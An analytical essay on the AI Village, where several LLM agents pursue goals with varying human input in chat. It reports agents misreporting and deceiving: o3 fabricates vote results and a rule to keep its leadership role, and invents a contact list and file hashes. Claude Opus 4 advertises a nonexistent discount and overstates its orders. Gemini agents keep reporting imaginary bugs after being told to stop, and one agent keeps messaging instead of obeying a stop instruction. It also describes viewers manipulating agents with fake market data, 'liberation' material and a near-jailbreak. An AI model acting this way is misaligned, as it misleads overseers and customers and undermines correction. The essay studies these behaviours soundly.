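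Tekofsky puts the attendance at 23, Schiavo at "20-odd" in one place and about 25 in another, and AI Digest's narrative at about 25. Schiavo knew most of the attendees, including her fiancé and one of her bosses at Eleos, and others were interested in AI safety. One person said they had flown in from Austin, Texas. Schiavo does not mention inviting her friends, and people who work on AI in San Francisco may well have heard of the event separately. Either way, because she knew most of the people there, the attendance is weak evidence that the agents could attract strangers. Two people had already agreed to run the event, so it could probably have gone ahead without Schiavo, though perhaps with a smaller audience.

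Schiavo started reading at 7:05 and counted the votes aloud so that the agents could follow them on the stream. After the first vote, she noticed that the next part of the agents' story made no sense and asked them for help in the chat. They edited the slides while the audience waited, and nobody seems to have told them what to write. Tekofsky credits Claude Opus 4 with the correction, but Schiavo remembers Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the most helpful.

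Towards the end, the agents tried to order food. Tekofsky attributes the idea to a viewer in the chat. Schiavo remembers the agents deciding to do it to thank her for hosting, but she may have missed the viewer's message because she was running the event. She suggested cheese pizza, and the agents, who had no credit card, went from one delivery website to another.

While the agents were still trying to order pizza, a man from a running group offered the audience some cheese pizzas left over from the group's annual picnic. This was a coincidence, since the agents had not managed to order anything and the runners had been sitting out of earshot. Schiavo and Tekofsky both count three pizzas, while an attendee called imago remembered two. In the chat, imago told Claude Opus 4 that it had not ordered them. This was useful because an agent that had just been trying to buy cheese pizza could easily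 have recorded the delivery as a success.

After the event, the agents sent out a survey that included a question about cake flavours, and they proposed a second gathering. Schiavo offered to buy the cake and up to $100 of other supplies, and Eleos offered $250. According to Tekofsky's recap, an encore picnic took place. The agents had a better reason to plan the second event, since people had come to the first and enjoyed it, but Schiavo's offers also made it much easier to hold.

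*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), a paper that compares tests of agents on long real-world tasks, lists the human role in the AI Village as "Setup-only". The achievements in that entry come from later goals. The label does not fit the 2025 story event, because people suggested the idea, ended the search for a venue, supplied a livestreamer and taught the agents to share a link. It would not fit the Village's June 2026 event either, because the organisers set the goal and provided Schiavo's help with a $1,000 budget. That event drew 15 people, according to AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026).

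### Distractions and an election

Some viewers helped with the event, while others distracted the agents from it by asking for emails about budgies and encouraging them to look at pictures of cats. These requests resemble the diversions during the fundraiser, and there is no sign that they had a lasting effect.

The "Liberation protocol" was potentially more serious. Tekofsky lists it among the ways viewers hindered the agents, but doesn't explain it. AI Digest's narrative mentions viewers posting links to philosophical material about "AI consciousness liberation" on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is probably the same thing. Judging by the name, it encouraged the agents to think of themselves as conscious beings in need of freedom. An agent that accepted this might treat every later instruction differently, whereas a request for an email about budgies is over once the email is sent.

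According to the narrative, the agents spent hours on this material. AI Digest's timeline lists 48 hours of running time for the whole goal, so losing even two or three would have been noticeable. But the agents returned to the event, and none of the accounts describes an agent refusing to work on it because of the protocol. We can call this a distraction, but there is no evidence that viewers persuaded the agents to adopt a different goal.

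Other suggestions are harder to classify. One viewer proposed that the agents keep personal diaries, and o3 wrote at least one entry. Tekofsky points out that a diary could support an agent's long-term memory or just take up its time.

Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that the people who stayed and wrote most of the chat messages were usually helpful. He thought they helped partly because the agents were likeable and it was endearing to watch them struggle. If he is right, the agents received some of their help because of their manner, even without asking, and less likeable agents might have received fewer offers to make phone calls.

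Viewers also tried to change how the agents organised themselves. o3 had given itself the title of operations lead and issued instructions to the others. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky recounts that people in the chat urged the agents to hold an election. Claude 3.7 Sonnet voted to keep o3, Claude Opus 4 voted against, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the vote because it was stuck in a computer session. o3 concluded that it should stay by default, and Binksmith notes that it cited a nonexistent rule about missing votes.

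Viewers then encouraged a public vote. When they asked for the results, o3 made them up in its own favour without looking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked and found that 9 of the 13 votes had gone against o3, which then gave up the position. The election was the viewers' idea, so it doesn't show that the agents would have objected to o3's leadership. o3's behaviour is more informative, because nobody had asked it to invent a rule or a result, but it made up so many other things that we cannot tell whether it was trying to keep the job.

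### The contact list that never existed

The most damaging thing o3 made up was a list of 93 people to invite. Tekofsky knows of no reason why it did so. o3 told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look up the list, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contents.

Several people repeatedly told the agents that the list had never existed, but the agents kept looking for it. o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for missing files. A computer calculates these codes from a file's contents, so nobody could have calculated them for files that were not there. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much the same and also included three venues.

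The dates are slightly unclear. Tekofsky recounts the search after the choice of Dolores Park, which would put it between about 10 and 13 June. In AI Digest's narrative, the agents refer to the list by 3 June, so the claim may have been in their memories for a week before they began searching in earnest. On 13 June Binksmith told the agents "categorically" that they were wrong to think their form had received responses that were then lost. He explained that one of them had probably hallucinated this and the others had copied it into their memories. The claim about lost responses was most likely another version of the false claim about the list.

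Binksmith's explanation accounts for much of the problem. The list was in the agents' memories, so it came up each time they decided what to do. A viewer's denial was a single chat message that would soon drop out of the recent messages unless an agent wrote it down. To remove the error permanently, all four agents had to correct their own notes. If one didn't, it could mention the list again, and the others could treat it as new information.

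Kozobarich describes how this gets worse when several agents work together. One agent invents a detail to fill a gap, others document it, and they then base decisions on it. The agents seemed to have several sources for the list, but all of them originally came from o3. The empty file made matters worse because it had the right name and number, so an agent that found it in the records could reasonably conclude that the contents had gone missing.

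The agents also had good reason to expect files to go missing. During the previous month, they had gotten error messages when opening documents that did exist, and the draft of "Resonance" turned out to be split across several files. Failing to find the list would therefore not have been strong evidence to them that it did not exist. People could truthfully tell the agents that there was no such file, but they could not prove it.

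The agents also had little reason to trust a denial from the chat, where viewers had a record of mischief and looked no different from organisers. o3, by contrast, was a colleague that spoke confidently and claimed to be in charge. Tekofsky observes that the other agents tended to take things at face value, so they could easily believe a false claim from o3 over a correction from the chat.

We do not know why o3 came up with the number 93. Tekofsky's later analysis offers a possible explanation. When o3 lacks information, it often invents a plausible placeholder, such as a name or a password, and saves it to its memory. After o3 has shortened its notes a few times, they may no longer show that the placeholder was invented. AI Digest compared the agents and found that o3 did this far more than the others. The list could have begun as an example or a target for invitations, but nobody has traced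 its first appearance.

The agents gave up on real things easily, so persistence alone may not explain the length of the search. Gemini 2.5 Pro had made artwork for the story and emailed one image to all the agents, who ignored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro never shared the rest, and the organisers recovered it from the agent's computer after the event. Tekofsky writes that AI Digest was still exploring why only some information enters the agents' collective memory.

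The agents therefore accepted suggestions much more readily than denials. They took up a mascot and a new venue almost at once, because these suggestions gave them something to do and did not contradict their notes. After a denial, they had to stop doing something and work out what to do next. Binksmith's correction about the credit card had an immediate effect, but o3 had only just mentioned the card, and the agents still went on to assume that they had money.

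Direct instructions could fail in a similar way. In May, somebody told Gemini 2.5 Pro to stop using its computer. Instead of stopping, it sent more than 40 messages in a row announcing that it was about to, until Binksmith intervened.

The agents eventually accepted that the list had never existed. Binksmith's message may have persuaded them, since he explained their false memory as well as denying that the list existed, and they had learned that he could fix things in the Village. They may also have run out of places to look. The search took four of their last seven working days before the event, and they did not check the form with the real sign-ups until two days before it.

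## The 2025 merchandise contest and the closing of the public chat

After the story event in June 2025, the agents had a week's holiday, with viewers still in the chat. According to AI Digest's timeline, a viewer with an "esoteric productivity framework" came close to jailbreaking the agents (getting them to drop their usual rules). Gemini 2.5 Pro accidentally tweeted its password while looking for technical support, then spent three days going through the Firefox browser's source code to fix what it thought was a bug. It blamed bugs for many more of its difficulties in the following weeks.

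On Thursday 26 June Binksmith announced the next goal. Each agent was to open its own online shop, and the one with the highest profit would win. The competitors were Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had worked as a team until then. The organisers had chosen the goal and the measure of success, so viewers could influence only what the agents sold, how they sold it and whether anyone bought it.

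The agents had no money for stock, but they could use a print-on-demand service such as Printful, which prints a shirt or sticker only after a customer orders it. They could not prove their identity, though. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that such services may scan a person's ID, so a shop needs a legal human behind it, and he gave the agents his own details for these checks. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, planned to offer the agents a licence to sell the show's merchandise, but no account of the contest mentions a deal.

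### Squirrels, bears and goldfish

The best-known example of steering in the contest came on its second day. Gemini 2.5 Pro gives the times in *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, an account that AI Digest's staff published with corrections. At 18:32 on 27 June, Gemini was planning a design of a neural network blooming like a flower. At 18:49, a viewer called BearSquirrel announced that squirrel-related stocks had dropped and Japanese bears were up. By 18:58, Gemini had abandoned the flower for a bear in the style of ukiyo-e, traditional Japanese woodblock prints.

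Other viewers joined in under names such as POTUS_live and SEC Squirrel, after the US president and stock market regulator. According to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, a narrative by Claude Sonnet 4.5, they told the agents that squirrel merchandise was up 225%, that a presidential decree had subsidised Japanese bears by 35% and that goldfish had surged by 9,872%. One viewer said the European Union had banned squirrel merchandise over an eavesdropping scandal.

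Two agents changed their designs because of the market news. Gemini 2.5 Pro made its bear, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a shirt for an "AI VILLAGE SQUIRREL SQUAD". There is no record of Claude Opus 4 or o3 doing the same. According to a caption that staff added to Gemini's account, only Gemini followed through and sold something inspired by the figures, although the narrative describes the agents in general as having fallen for them. The squirrel shirt presumably never went on sale.

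Gemini explains the change as adapting to clear demand. It wrote this weeks later and got several other things wrong, so its explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. But the new design came nine minutes after the message, which leaves little doubt that the viewers caused the change. An agent with a web browser could have checked whether a president had subsidised bears. But the people inventing the figures were also among the most likely customers, and a shirt with an in-joke about squirrels might well have sold better to them than one showing a flowering neural network. The figures, though worthless as economics, could still have been a fair hint about what this audience would buy. AI Digest has not published a breakdown of what customers ordered, so we can't tell.

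Gemini uploaded its T-shirt based on the viewers' bear joke around 10 July, about a week after the organisers had closed the chat to the public. Claude 3.7 Sonnet built its marketing around Japanese cultural themes, and after the contest the two agents compiled a document on Japanese design principles. Nobody has traced why Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose this theme, but the viewers' bear joke is the earliest mention of Japan in the accounts of the contest.

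### A shop name and a villain

Viewers also did a lot to get the shops open by solving CAPTCHAs when Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for help in the chat. o3 had picked a different service, Redbubble, and got stuck on a series of picture puzzles about a toy airplane in a claw machine. There is no mention of o3 asking anyone for help. Some of the difference between the agents' early results may therefore come from which agents asked for help, and the asking was something they did themselves.

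Claude Opus 4 then spent more than 75 minutes trying to make Printful's "Create store" button work. It inspected the page's code and tried other platforms. On 30 June somebody called paleink, presumably a viewer, pointed out that the button was fine and the shop's name was too long. Claude Opus 4 shortened the name to "AIV Store", published a product and an hour and a quarter later reported its first sale, an order for AI Village stickers. The contest had run for only about four hours by the start of 30 June, so the agent had spent nearly a third of its working time looking for a bug that did not exist.

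The viewer had no part in the decision to sell stickers but helped carry it out. Without the remark, the eventual winner might have opened its store days later.

A viewer also suggested that Claude Opus 4 adopt the persona of a "dark overlord". Although the model had once kept a log of people in the chat not to trust, it took up the idea enthusiastically and wrote in character for days. AI Digest's profile *Claude Opus 4* quotes a message that begins "MINIONS! The Quick Store creation form has appeared!" and ends in evil laughter. Binksmith eventually asked the model to stop.

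The persona changed how the agent talked, but no one has reported that it changed what the agent sold. *The Personalities of the AI Village* leaves open whether the persona helped or hurt sales. It could have helped if people who enjoyed the performance went on to buy a sticker. The viewer came up with the idea, but Claude Opus 4 seems to have added the cape, the minions and the empire itself. Those additions are decent evidence that the model readily elaborates on a role, but they aren't evidence that it would have cast itself as a villain.

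### When the chat closed, and why

The organisers closed the chat to the public partway through the contest. In a note on Gemini 2.5 Pro's account, they explain that they wanted to see what strategies the agents would adopt, and how well they would carry them out, "without advice from humans in chat". They do not mention the false market data, which was only days old, and the reason they give applies to good advice as well as bad.

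We can date the switch to within a few days. In the note, it comes "at this point", just after a remark that the villain persona started only once Gemini had its shop up. According to another note, the shop was up 13 days before the end, which means 2 July counting back from the deadline on 15 July, or 3 July counting back from the announcement of the results. The staff also wrote that Gemini uploaded its T-shirt with five days to spare, which means 10 or 11 July. This fits with staff getting Gemini's computer working again on 10 July, so they were probably counting calendar days.

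The message about minions doesn't quite fit the staff's recollection. Claude Opus 4 was already in character in that message while creating a shop, but it had created its first shop on 30 June, before Gemini had any. Either Opus 4 made a second shop or the persona began earlier than the staff remember. But the chat was still open on 30 June, when paleink explained the problem with the name, and Tekofsky's review describes July to September as a period with no humans in the chat, so the best estimate is that the chat closed in the first days of July.

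Binksmith, however, says the chat was open from April to August 2025. He also gives a somewhat different reason for closing it, that more capable models could soon act independently. That reason cannot explain why the chat closed in July, because the same four agents were in the Village from late May until 18 August.

A message that Binksmith sent on 16 July, which AI Digest has published in full, resolves most of the conflict. In it, Binksmith announced the contest's results and the start of another holiday. He told the agents that the organisers had "re-opened up the chat" and that viewers might drop by and suggest things, but that there was "no need to follow instructions or suggestions from chatters". The organisers had therefore closed the chat in early July for a goal and reopened it for the free time afterwards.

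The holiday ended on 18 July, when the organisers asked the agents to design a benchmark, and by Tekofsky's account the agents then worked without viewers again. The next holiday began on 13 August. If the organisers followed the same practice, viewers came back for a few days, and August, the month Binksmith gave, would be the last in which the public could write in the chat. But AI Digest's narrative of that holiday names only Binksmith and Zak Miller in the chat and mentions no viewers. According to AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025), Binksmith announced the end of the holiday on 18 August, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 joined the same day. Their arrival would fit his remark about more capable models if the chat closed permanently around then. He was writing almost a year later, though, and may have got the month wrong by one.

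| Dates in 2025 | Who could write in the chat | How firm this is |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April to about 2 July | Any viewer | Firm, except for the exact last day |
| About 3 July to 15 July | Agents, organisers and invited helpers | Firm, except for the exact first day |
| 16 and 17 July | Any viewer | Firm: Binksmith announced it at the time |
| 18 July to 12 August | Agents, organisers and invited helpers | Likely, from Tekofsky's review |
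| 13 August to the end of the month | Unclear, perhaps viewers during free time | An inference from Binksmith's dates |
| From September | Agents, organisers and invited helpers | Firm: Tekofsky and Binksmith agree |

Tekofsky's and Binksmith's descriptions of the summer are both too simple. Sorting the agents' conduct into "with viewers" and "without viewers" requires checking each day, especially holidays.

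### Selling without viewers in the chat

If the chat closed on 2 or 3 July, viewers could talk to the agents for about the first third of the contest. According to AI Digest's narrative, the organisers also clarified the rules on 3 July, telling the agents that they were competing individually and had no money for advertisements. Until then, the agents had been writing troubleshooting guides for one another in shared folders. This clarification may have contributed as much as the viewers' absence to the aggressive marketing that followed.

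Claude Opus 4 found Telegraph, a site where anyone can publish without verifying an email address, and posted more than 25 articles there. In one, it announced "Order #20: The Most Important Purchase in AI Village History". In another, it promised a "mystery discount" of 38.5%. The discount did not exist, and o3 published its own article saying so after testing the checkout. The narrative dates this to four days after the contest ended, but Gemini 2.5 Pro puts it on 14 July, which must be closer to the actual date. Claude Opus 4 then presented o3's article as part of the mystery.

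There is no sign that a person proposed any of this. The articles are among the better evidence from 2025 of what an agent does when it has to find its own way to sell something. Claude Opus 4 wrote a great deal and made some of it up. But it had few options, because it could not buy advertisements or create social media accounts, and the viewers who used to solve CAPTCHAs were gone. About the only sites it could still use were those that required no verification.

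The other agents had less success reaching the public. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote to influencers, but its emails bounced because it used addresses at "influencer.jp", which was not a real domain. It also thought it was running a Google advertising campaign that had never launched. o3 opened its shop only around 8 July. Reddit's automatic moderator removed every post it made, and the forum Hacker News locked it out.

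The accounts of the period after the chat closed include no requests for cat videos or news about goldfish, but the agents still lost time. Gemini reported a series of software faults: a "Publish" button that did not respond, a drawing program that kept opening, and a folder it could not reach. On 9 July it published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI" on Telegraph. It had already emailed the organisers' help desk but, according to the staff, ignored their reply.

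The next day Miller and a helper named Larissa, probably the Larissa Schiavo who had hosted the story event, joined the chat. Miller found that Gemini was clicking in the wrong places because it was misusing the tool that looks up a button's coordinates. They restarted the computer. In *Saving Gemini*, AI Digest recalls fixing the machine and talking with the agent "till it felt better". Tekofsky says the episode was possibly the first mental health intervention for an AI. At about this time, the agent's messages changed and it uploaded its shirt. It had received a working computer, an explanation and sympathy all at once, so we cannot say which made the difference.

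Gemini had a habit of blaming the software before the chat closed. It had spent much of its June holiday in Firefox's source code, and on the first day of the contest it blamed Firefox's password manager for blocking a form. Tekofsky suggests that Gemini's memory kept the habit going, because Gemini had recorded so many faults there that it expected the next misclick to be another. Closing the chat probably made the habit waste more time. A viewer had cut short Claude Opus 4's search for a broken button, but Gemini struggled for more than a week before anyone showed it what it was doing wrong. Some of the faults were real; the staff admit that Gemini's terminal had a problem at one point.

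The two periods cannot be compared any further, because the agents were opening a shop in the first and selling from it in the second. By the second period, they had also had more practice with Printful.

### The results, and who bought the goods

Binksmith took the official results from the agents' Printful accounts.

| Agent | Profit | Revenue | Orders | Orders the agent thought it had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
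| Claude Opus 4 | $126 | $564 | 24 | 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $68 | $198 | 8 | 8 |
| o3 | $39 | $111 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $22 | $106 | 4 | 0 |

The last column comes from the narrative and from Gemini's account. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right. On the final day o3 tried to order something from its own shop, apparently to avoid finishing without a sale, but could not enter the payment details in time. The four shops together took $979 and made $255 in profit. Tekofsky's figure of $200 "in sales" must be an approximation of the profit.

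The table also shows four orders for Gemini, so the AI-written narrative is wrong that it never managed to list a product. The narrative also gives o3 no sales, when it had eight. Gemini's own account is inaccurate too. It describes a race to list the bear T-shirt on Redbubble with a day to go, but the staff said the shirt had been in Gemini's Printful shop for days and that, as far as they know, the Redbubble attempt failed.

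AI Digest warns users of its dataset that the models writing these summaries did not see inside the agents' computer sessions, which probably explains both errors. They had the chat, where Gemini said it could not publish anything and o3 reported no orders. An agent that misread its own screen could therefore put a false statement into the history of the Village.

The results suggest that most customers did not come through the agents' marketing. o3's marketing failed on Reddit and Hacker News, and it had only two products and three Telegraph articles, yet it took more than one order a day in the week or so that its shop was open. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed about twice as long to reach the same number of orders. Gemini's best-known publication was a plea for rescue. People already watching the Village could find all four shops without advertising, and Tekofsky acknowledges that customers were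 often viewers, as RadicalWasp was.

One of Claude Opus 4's articles may unintentionally support this. It claimed that 47% of orders came between 5:42 and 7:51 in the evening and advised readers to expect a rush. The agent was unreliable about its orders, so the figure may mean nothing. But if its clock was set to universal time, the window almost exactly matches the two hours a day the Village ran, from 11 a.m. to 1 p.m. in California. The rush would then have come from people shopping while they watched.

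Claude Opus 4's lead of 24 orders to 8 is harder to explain by the audience alone, because all four agents had the same audience. Claude Opus 4 also opened its shop early, published the most and had played the villain, and any of these could account for the lead. It opened early partly thanks to the viewer who had noticed the long shop name.

### Two days with viewers back

Within 22 minutes of the chat reopening on 16 July, viewers found that most of the T-shirts were on sale in only one size, which the agents had missed throughout the contest. RadicalWasp had bought an extra small, the only size available, and it was too small to wear. Sellers on Printful have to select each size separately, which the agents had not understood. After one attempt to fix the problem, Claude Opus 4 had a shirt that was available only in 5XL.

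The agents probably lost sales this way, and the closed chat may have been part of the reason. Customers could still email, but if the chat had been open, someone would most likely have complained there within a day. The organisers had closed it to keep out advice about strategy, which also blocked ordinary complaints from buyers.

The agents returned to diversions just as quickly. At 18:27 a viewer called ectocarpus suggested a tabletop role-playing game. o3 volunteered to run one, and the agents played a team that broke into a large corporation. Less than half an hour earlier, Binksmith had told them that they did not have to follow suggestions. They were free to play and were not neglecting a goal, but the permission to ignore viewers seems to have made little difference to how readily they took up an idea.

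The next day paleink solved another of Gemini's supposed bugs. The "Continue" button would not work because Gemini was trying to sell shirts for less than Printful charged to make them. Not all the help worked. Miller kept telling o3 that Printful had a button for exporting data, but after hours of searching o3 concluded that its type of shop had no such feature.

The agents' next goal was to design a benchmark and test themselves on it. According to AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit*, they spent two weeks writing documents about it. They had done much the same during the charity fundraiser, when viewers were in the chat. This time they started the tests only after someone told them to.

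## Weeks in which the agents were told to choose their own goals

By late August 2025 the agents were working mostly without viewers in the chat, and the organisers had begun to give them whole weeks for projects of their own. Kozobarich says they get this chance every few weeks. Binksmith says in the Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?* that the project is meant partly to help people understand what the agents would do if left alone. These weeks look like the best place to find out, though the organisers opened each one with an announcement and each agent had notes from its earlier goals in its prompt.

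### August 2025: leftover projects

The goal for 25 to 29 August was "Pursue whatever you'd like to". That wording doesn't suggest or rule out anything, though Binksmith may have said more when he announced it. This week is also in the period when it is unclear whether viewers could write in the chat, but AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* mentions no viewers.

Most of the agents kept playing the online games they had competed to complete the week before. Claude Opus 4 continued with 2048, a puzzle in which the player merges numbered tiles, and Claude Opus 4.1 continued with Sudoku. Claude Opus 4.1 declared 13 puzzles in a row on one website impossible, though it had more likely put numbers in the wrong squares. On the Friday, Claude Opus 4 announced its "FIRST EVER 128 TILE", although AI Digest records it making a 256 tile during the contest. Its notes seem to have mentioned the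 game without recording its earlier score.

o3 spent the week looking for a spreadsheet called "Environment Matrix". The search went back to the holiday of 13 to 15 August, when most of the agents could not type into an online form they had made. AI Digest writes that o3 put together a matrix of the browsers they were using. During the games contest o3 ignored the games and scrolled through its browser history for all five days, always expecting to find the sheet a screen or two further on. In the free week it kept scrolling, searched the browser's database and finally wrote to the help desk. On 28 August the staff replied that the sheet "never existed". o3 may have put the matrix in a message or a report and remembered it as a spreadsheet. It responded by creating a new sheet, labelled "Reconstructed", for the team to fill in from memory.

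Kozobarich describes a similar case, possibly the same one, in which agents treated a correction about a nonexistent document as gaslighting. An instance of Claude Opus 4.5 later wrote a history of the Village that describes the incident as the moment when the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". Later agents could read that history, so the correction may have led them to distrust corrections.

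Gemini 2.5 Pro chose to document the "platform instabilities" it had run into, and the others joined in. They spent an hour at the end of the week trying to share two screenshots. When only Claude 3.7 Sonnet could open the files, they took this as proof that the platform was failing at random, though incorrect sharing settings would also explain it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own project, an eight-article newsletter on AI, is the only substantial one from that week with no obvious predecessor.

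The agents made few new choices when they were given the loosest invitation. This shows that an agent with no instructions will often continue its last task, but 2048 and Sudoku came from a contest the organisers had set.

### October 2025: two things ruled out

AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) reproduces a message of 6 October in which Binksmith told the agents that he would not give them a goal that week. He encouraged each agent to choose its own, alone or with a colleague, suggested that they not all pick the same thing, and asked them to state their goals at the start of each day. He also told them not to choose goals that involved creating documents or spreadsheets, and not to track or report supposed bugs, which he said were "not real" and came from their own mistakes.

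The agents went in quite different directions:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short programs that draw moving patterns, and finished six of these artworks.
- o3 tried to build a bot that would fetch NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro worked on an automated news service and, when it could not get access to the tools it needed, compiled a digest by hand.
- GPT-5 archived AI research papers and recorded a checksum for each file.
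- Claude Opus 4.1 compared online learning sites, then made a timeline of AI since 1950.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried out tools for visualising data and used one to map AI research papers.

Binksmith had mentioned none of these. Excluding spreadsheets left nearly everything else open and gave o3 no reason to pick a NASA bot over a poem. A proposal, by contrast, gives an agent a reason to do one particular thing, and may fully explain why the agent does it. We can therefore credit o3 with choosing the bot more confidently than we could credit Claude Opus 4 with choosing the viewer's mascot. However, the bot is a fairly standard exercise for people learning to program, so o3 may have picked it because its training data contained many examples.

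An exclusion also distorts the result, because if o3 would have made a spreadsheet, we see only its second choice. And the bans only partly worked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 passed each other a "percentile sheet" of scores from the personality tests the organisers had set in September. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a document on AI governance and a retrospective of the Village's first 190 days. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the week by testing four collaboration tools and finding "critical bugs" in every one. The narrative doesn't mention Binksmith objecting to any of this, and he seems to have been more concerned that the agents were waiting around.

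o3 kept away from spreadsheets, but it treated the bot much as it had treated the missing sheet. It was still fixing the indentation of a configuration file on its eighth attempt when the week ended. The organisers then asked the agents to build personal websites, and AI Digest reports that o3 went on debugging the bot alongside its site. o3's habit may have less to do with spreadsheets than with being unable to drop anything unfinished.

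### December 2025: a side-quest

For the week of 8 December the instruction was "Each agent: choose your own goal and pursue it!" Binksmith's one condition was that the agents drop their previous goal, forecasting the effects of AI, apparently because he had noticed how much they carried over from one goal to the next. He asked them to pick "something entirely new" and to note this in their memories. According to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), he also suggested a "side-quest" of emptying their email inboxes, since people had written to some of them.

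GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 made the side-quest their main pursuit and built elaborate systems to track contacts. Binksmith had said twice that it was only a side-quest, so their interest may be real. But an agent with no interest in email would have had the same reason to start. Tekofsky recalls Gemini 3 Pro completing an inbox-zero goal by archiving every message at once, which suggests it was satisfying a request and had little wish to correspond with anyone.

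Claude Opus 4.5's choice is the hardest to judge. It spent the week exchanging philosophical letters about AI consciousness with several people and other instances of Claude, and published a piece, "Two Coastlines, One Water", on different ways for an AI to have an identity. This looks more like a personal interest than anything else the agents did that week, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correspondence too. But Binksmith had just told the agents that people wanted to talk to them, and people who write to an AI agent are more likely than most to be curious about AI minds. His message could therefore have prompted the letters, and the correspondents could have brought up the subject. We would need to see who raised it first before crediting it to the agent.

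DeepSeek-V3.2, a text-only model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was less influenced by the message. It found that the Village's website offered its data in a form programs can read, and built a dashboard of the agents' activity.

Binksmith had not repeated the October ban on bug reports, and the two Gemini agents immediately resumed writing them. They invented a "Friction Coefficient" and compiled an "Atlas of Friction" with entries such as "The Toast Blockade". On the second day Binksmith told them that the vast majority of these problems came from their own wrong inputs, and that both of them were particularly prone to mistaking such errors for bugs. The agents accepted this at once, and one concluded, "I must pivot immediately." Gemini 3 Pro continued to document friction but now blamed the agents for it, writing a "User Guide to a Stable Reality" that included the law "The environment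 is stable. We are clumsy."

### January 2026: an agent sets the goal

On 5 January the organisers tried a different arrangement, telling the agents to "Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!" AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!* describes how GPT-5 drew up a timetable and a ballot form that nobody published. The agents voted in the chat instead, each approving as many candidates as it liked. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied with nine approvals each. DeepSeek-V3.2 won the runoff by seven votes to one and announced that the team would make an interactive fiction game about the AI Village.

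The organisers did not propose the game, so this is one of the clearer cases of an agent setting a goal for the Village. But only DeepSeek-V3.2 chose it. The other agents were assigned the game, just as they would have been if Binksmith had set it, so we can infer little from their enthusiasm about what they would have picked. DeepSeek-V3.2 also had fewer options than the others. It cannot process images, so Binksmith and his colleagues give it only a command line, and a text game is one of the few kinds it could work on directly. Some of the other agents had also written interactive fiction for the 2025 story event and could have suggested the idea.

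The agents spent three more days repairing the game, and each fix introduced a new fault. On the second day they were nearly diverted by an old reminder in the software that still told them to elect a leader. GPT-5.1 ruled that the leader's term lasted a week, but they held a second vote on the Friday anyway and confirmed DeepSeek-V3.2 by nine votes to none. DeepSeek-V3.2 then chose a knowledge base of the Village's recent history as the next project. The agents merged 40 entries, but DeepSeek-V3.2 could not transfer the finished archive off its own machine. It tried to post the file in the chat as 12 blocks of text, but the first block was too long.

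### February 2026: no sleeping, waiting or monitoring

Tekofsky opened the next free week on 16 February with a longer message, reproduced in full in AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026). She said the agents could first finish their previous goal, for which volunteers had cleaned up a park in New York. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would retire that week because Anthropic was withdrawing the model. Tekofsky noted that it had run for 928 hours over 293 days, longer than any other agent. She encouraged the agents to pick "something new and different" and urged them "not to sleep, wait, or monitor".

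Several projects were not very new. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a toolkit for organising clean-ups, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a framework for community action, and DeepSeek-V3.2 made another dashboard. But most of the week's effort went into documenting the Village's own past. The agents assembled a "Time Capsule" of more than 50 documents and a handbook of 46 sections. They also compiled a log of events that grew from 55 entries to 487 in two days. A dozen agents reserved blocks of entry numbers in the log to avoid overwriting one another.

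Tekofsky's news about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the longest-serving agent at 293 days, certainly led to the farewell messages and could easily have turned the other agents towards history. It can't be the only cause, because Claude Opus 4.1 had written its retrospective in October and DeepSeek-V3.2 had picked the knowledge base in January, apparently without anyone suggesting either. The agents also have more text about their own past than about any other subject, both in their memories and in the searchable chat record.

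The request not to wait makes the quantity of work harder to interpret, because an agent that has finished something and may not stop will start something else, whether or not it is keen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 joined the Village on 18 February, two days after Tekofsky's message, and may never have seen the request. It wrote 24 essays about the problems of groups of AI agents on its first day and had written 52 by the end of the next. In the last one it admitted to "synthesizing a series I mostly haven't read". The same thing happened that summer with Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote 1,000 short essays in one working day while it was among a group of agents pursuing individual goals, according to AI Digest's *Compete to be the best AI Assistant!* (2026).

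### Habits that survived instructions

The agents' habit of reporting supposed bugs is the best-documented one in the Village because the organisers tried so many times to end it. AI Digest describes the later episodes in *Build your own interactive world!*, *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* and *Pick your own goal (agents bid 3.7 Sonnet farewell)* (all 2026).

| Period | What the organisers asked for | What the agents did about "bugs" |
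|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | A debate tournament, with repeated reminders to return to it | Several agents dropped the debates to document bugs, then failed to reproduce 48% of them |
| October 2025 | Any goal except documents and bug reports | Gemini 2.5 Pro reported critical bugs in four tools |
| December 2025 | Any new goal | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro compiled the atlas until Binksmith corrected them |
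| February 2026 | Any new goal | Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote up its failure to build an email tool as a study of the "Friction Coefficient" |
| April 2026 | An online world for visitors to explore | Gemini 2.5 Pro designed one that simulated corrupt files and "Zombie Windows", and never published it |
| June 2026 | Beating as many games as possible | Gemini 2.5 Pro investigated a "hostile environment" and finished no games |

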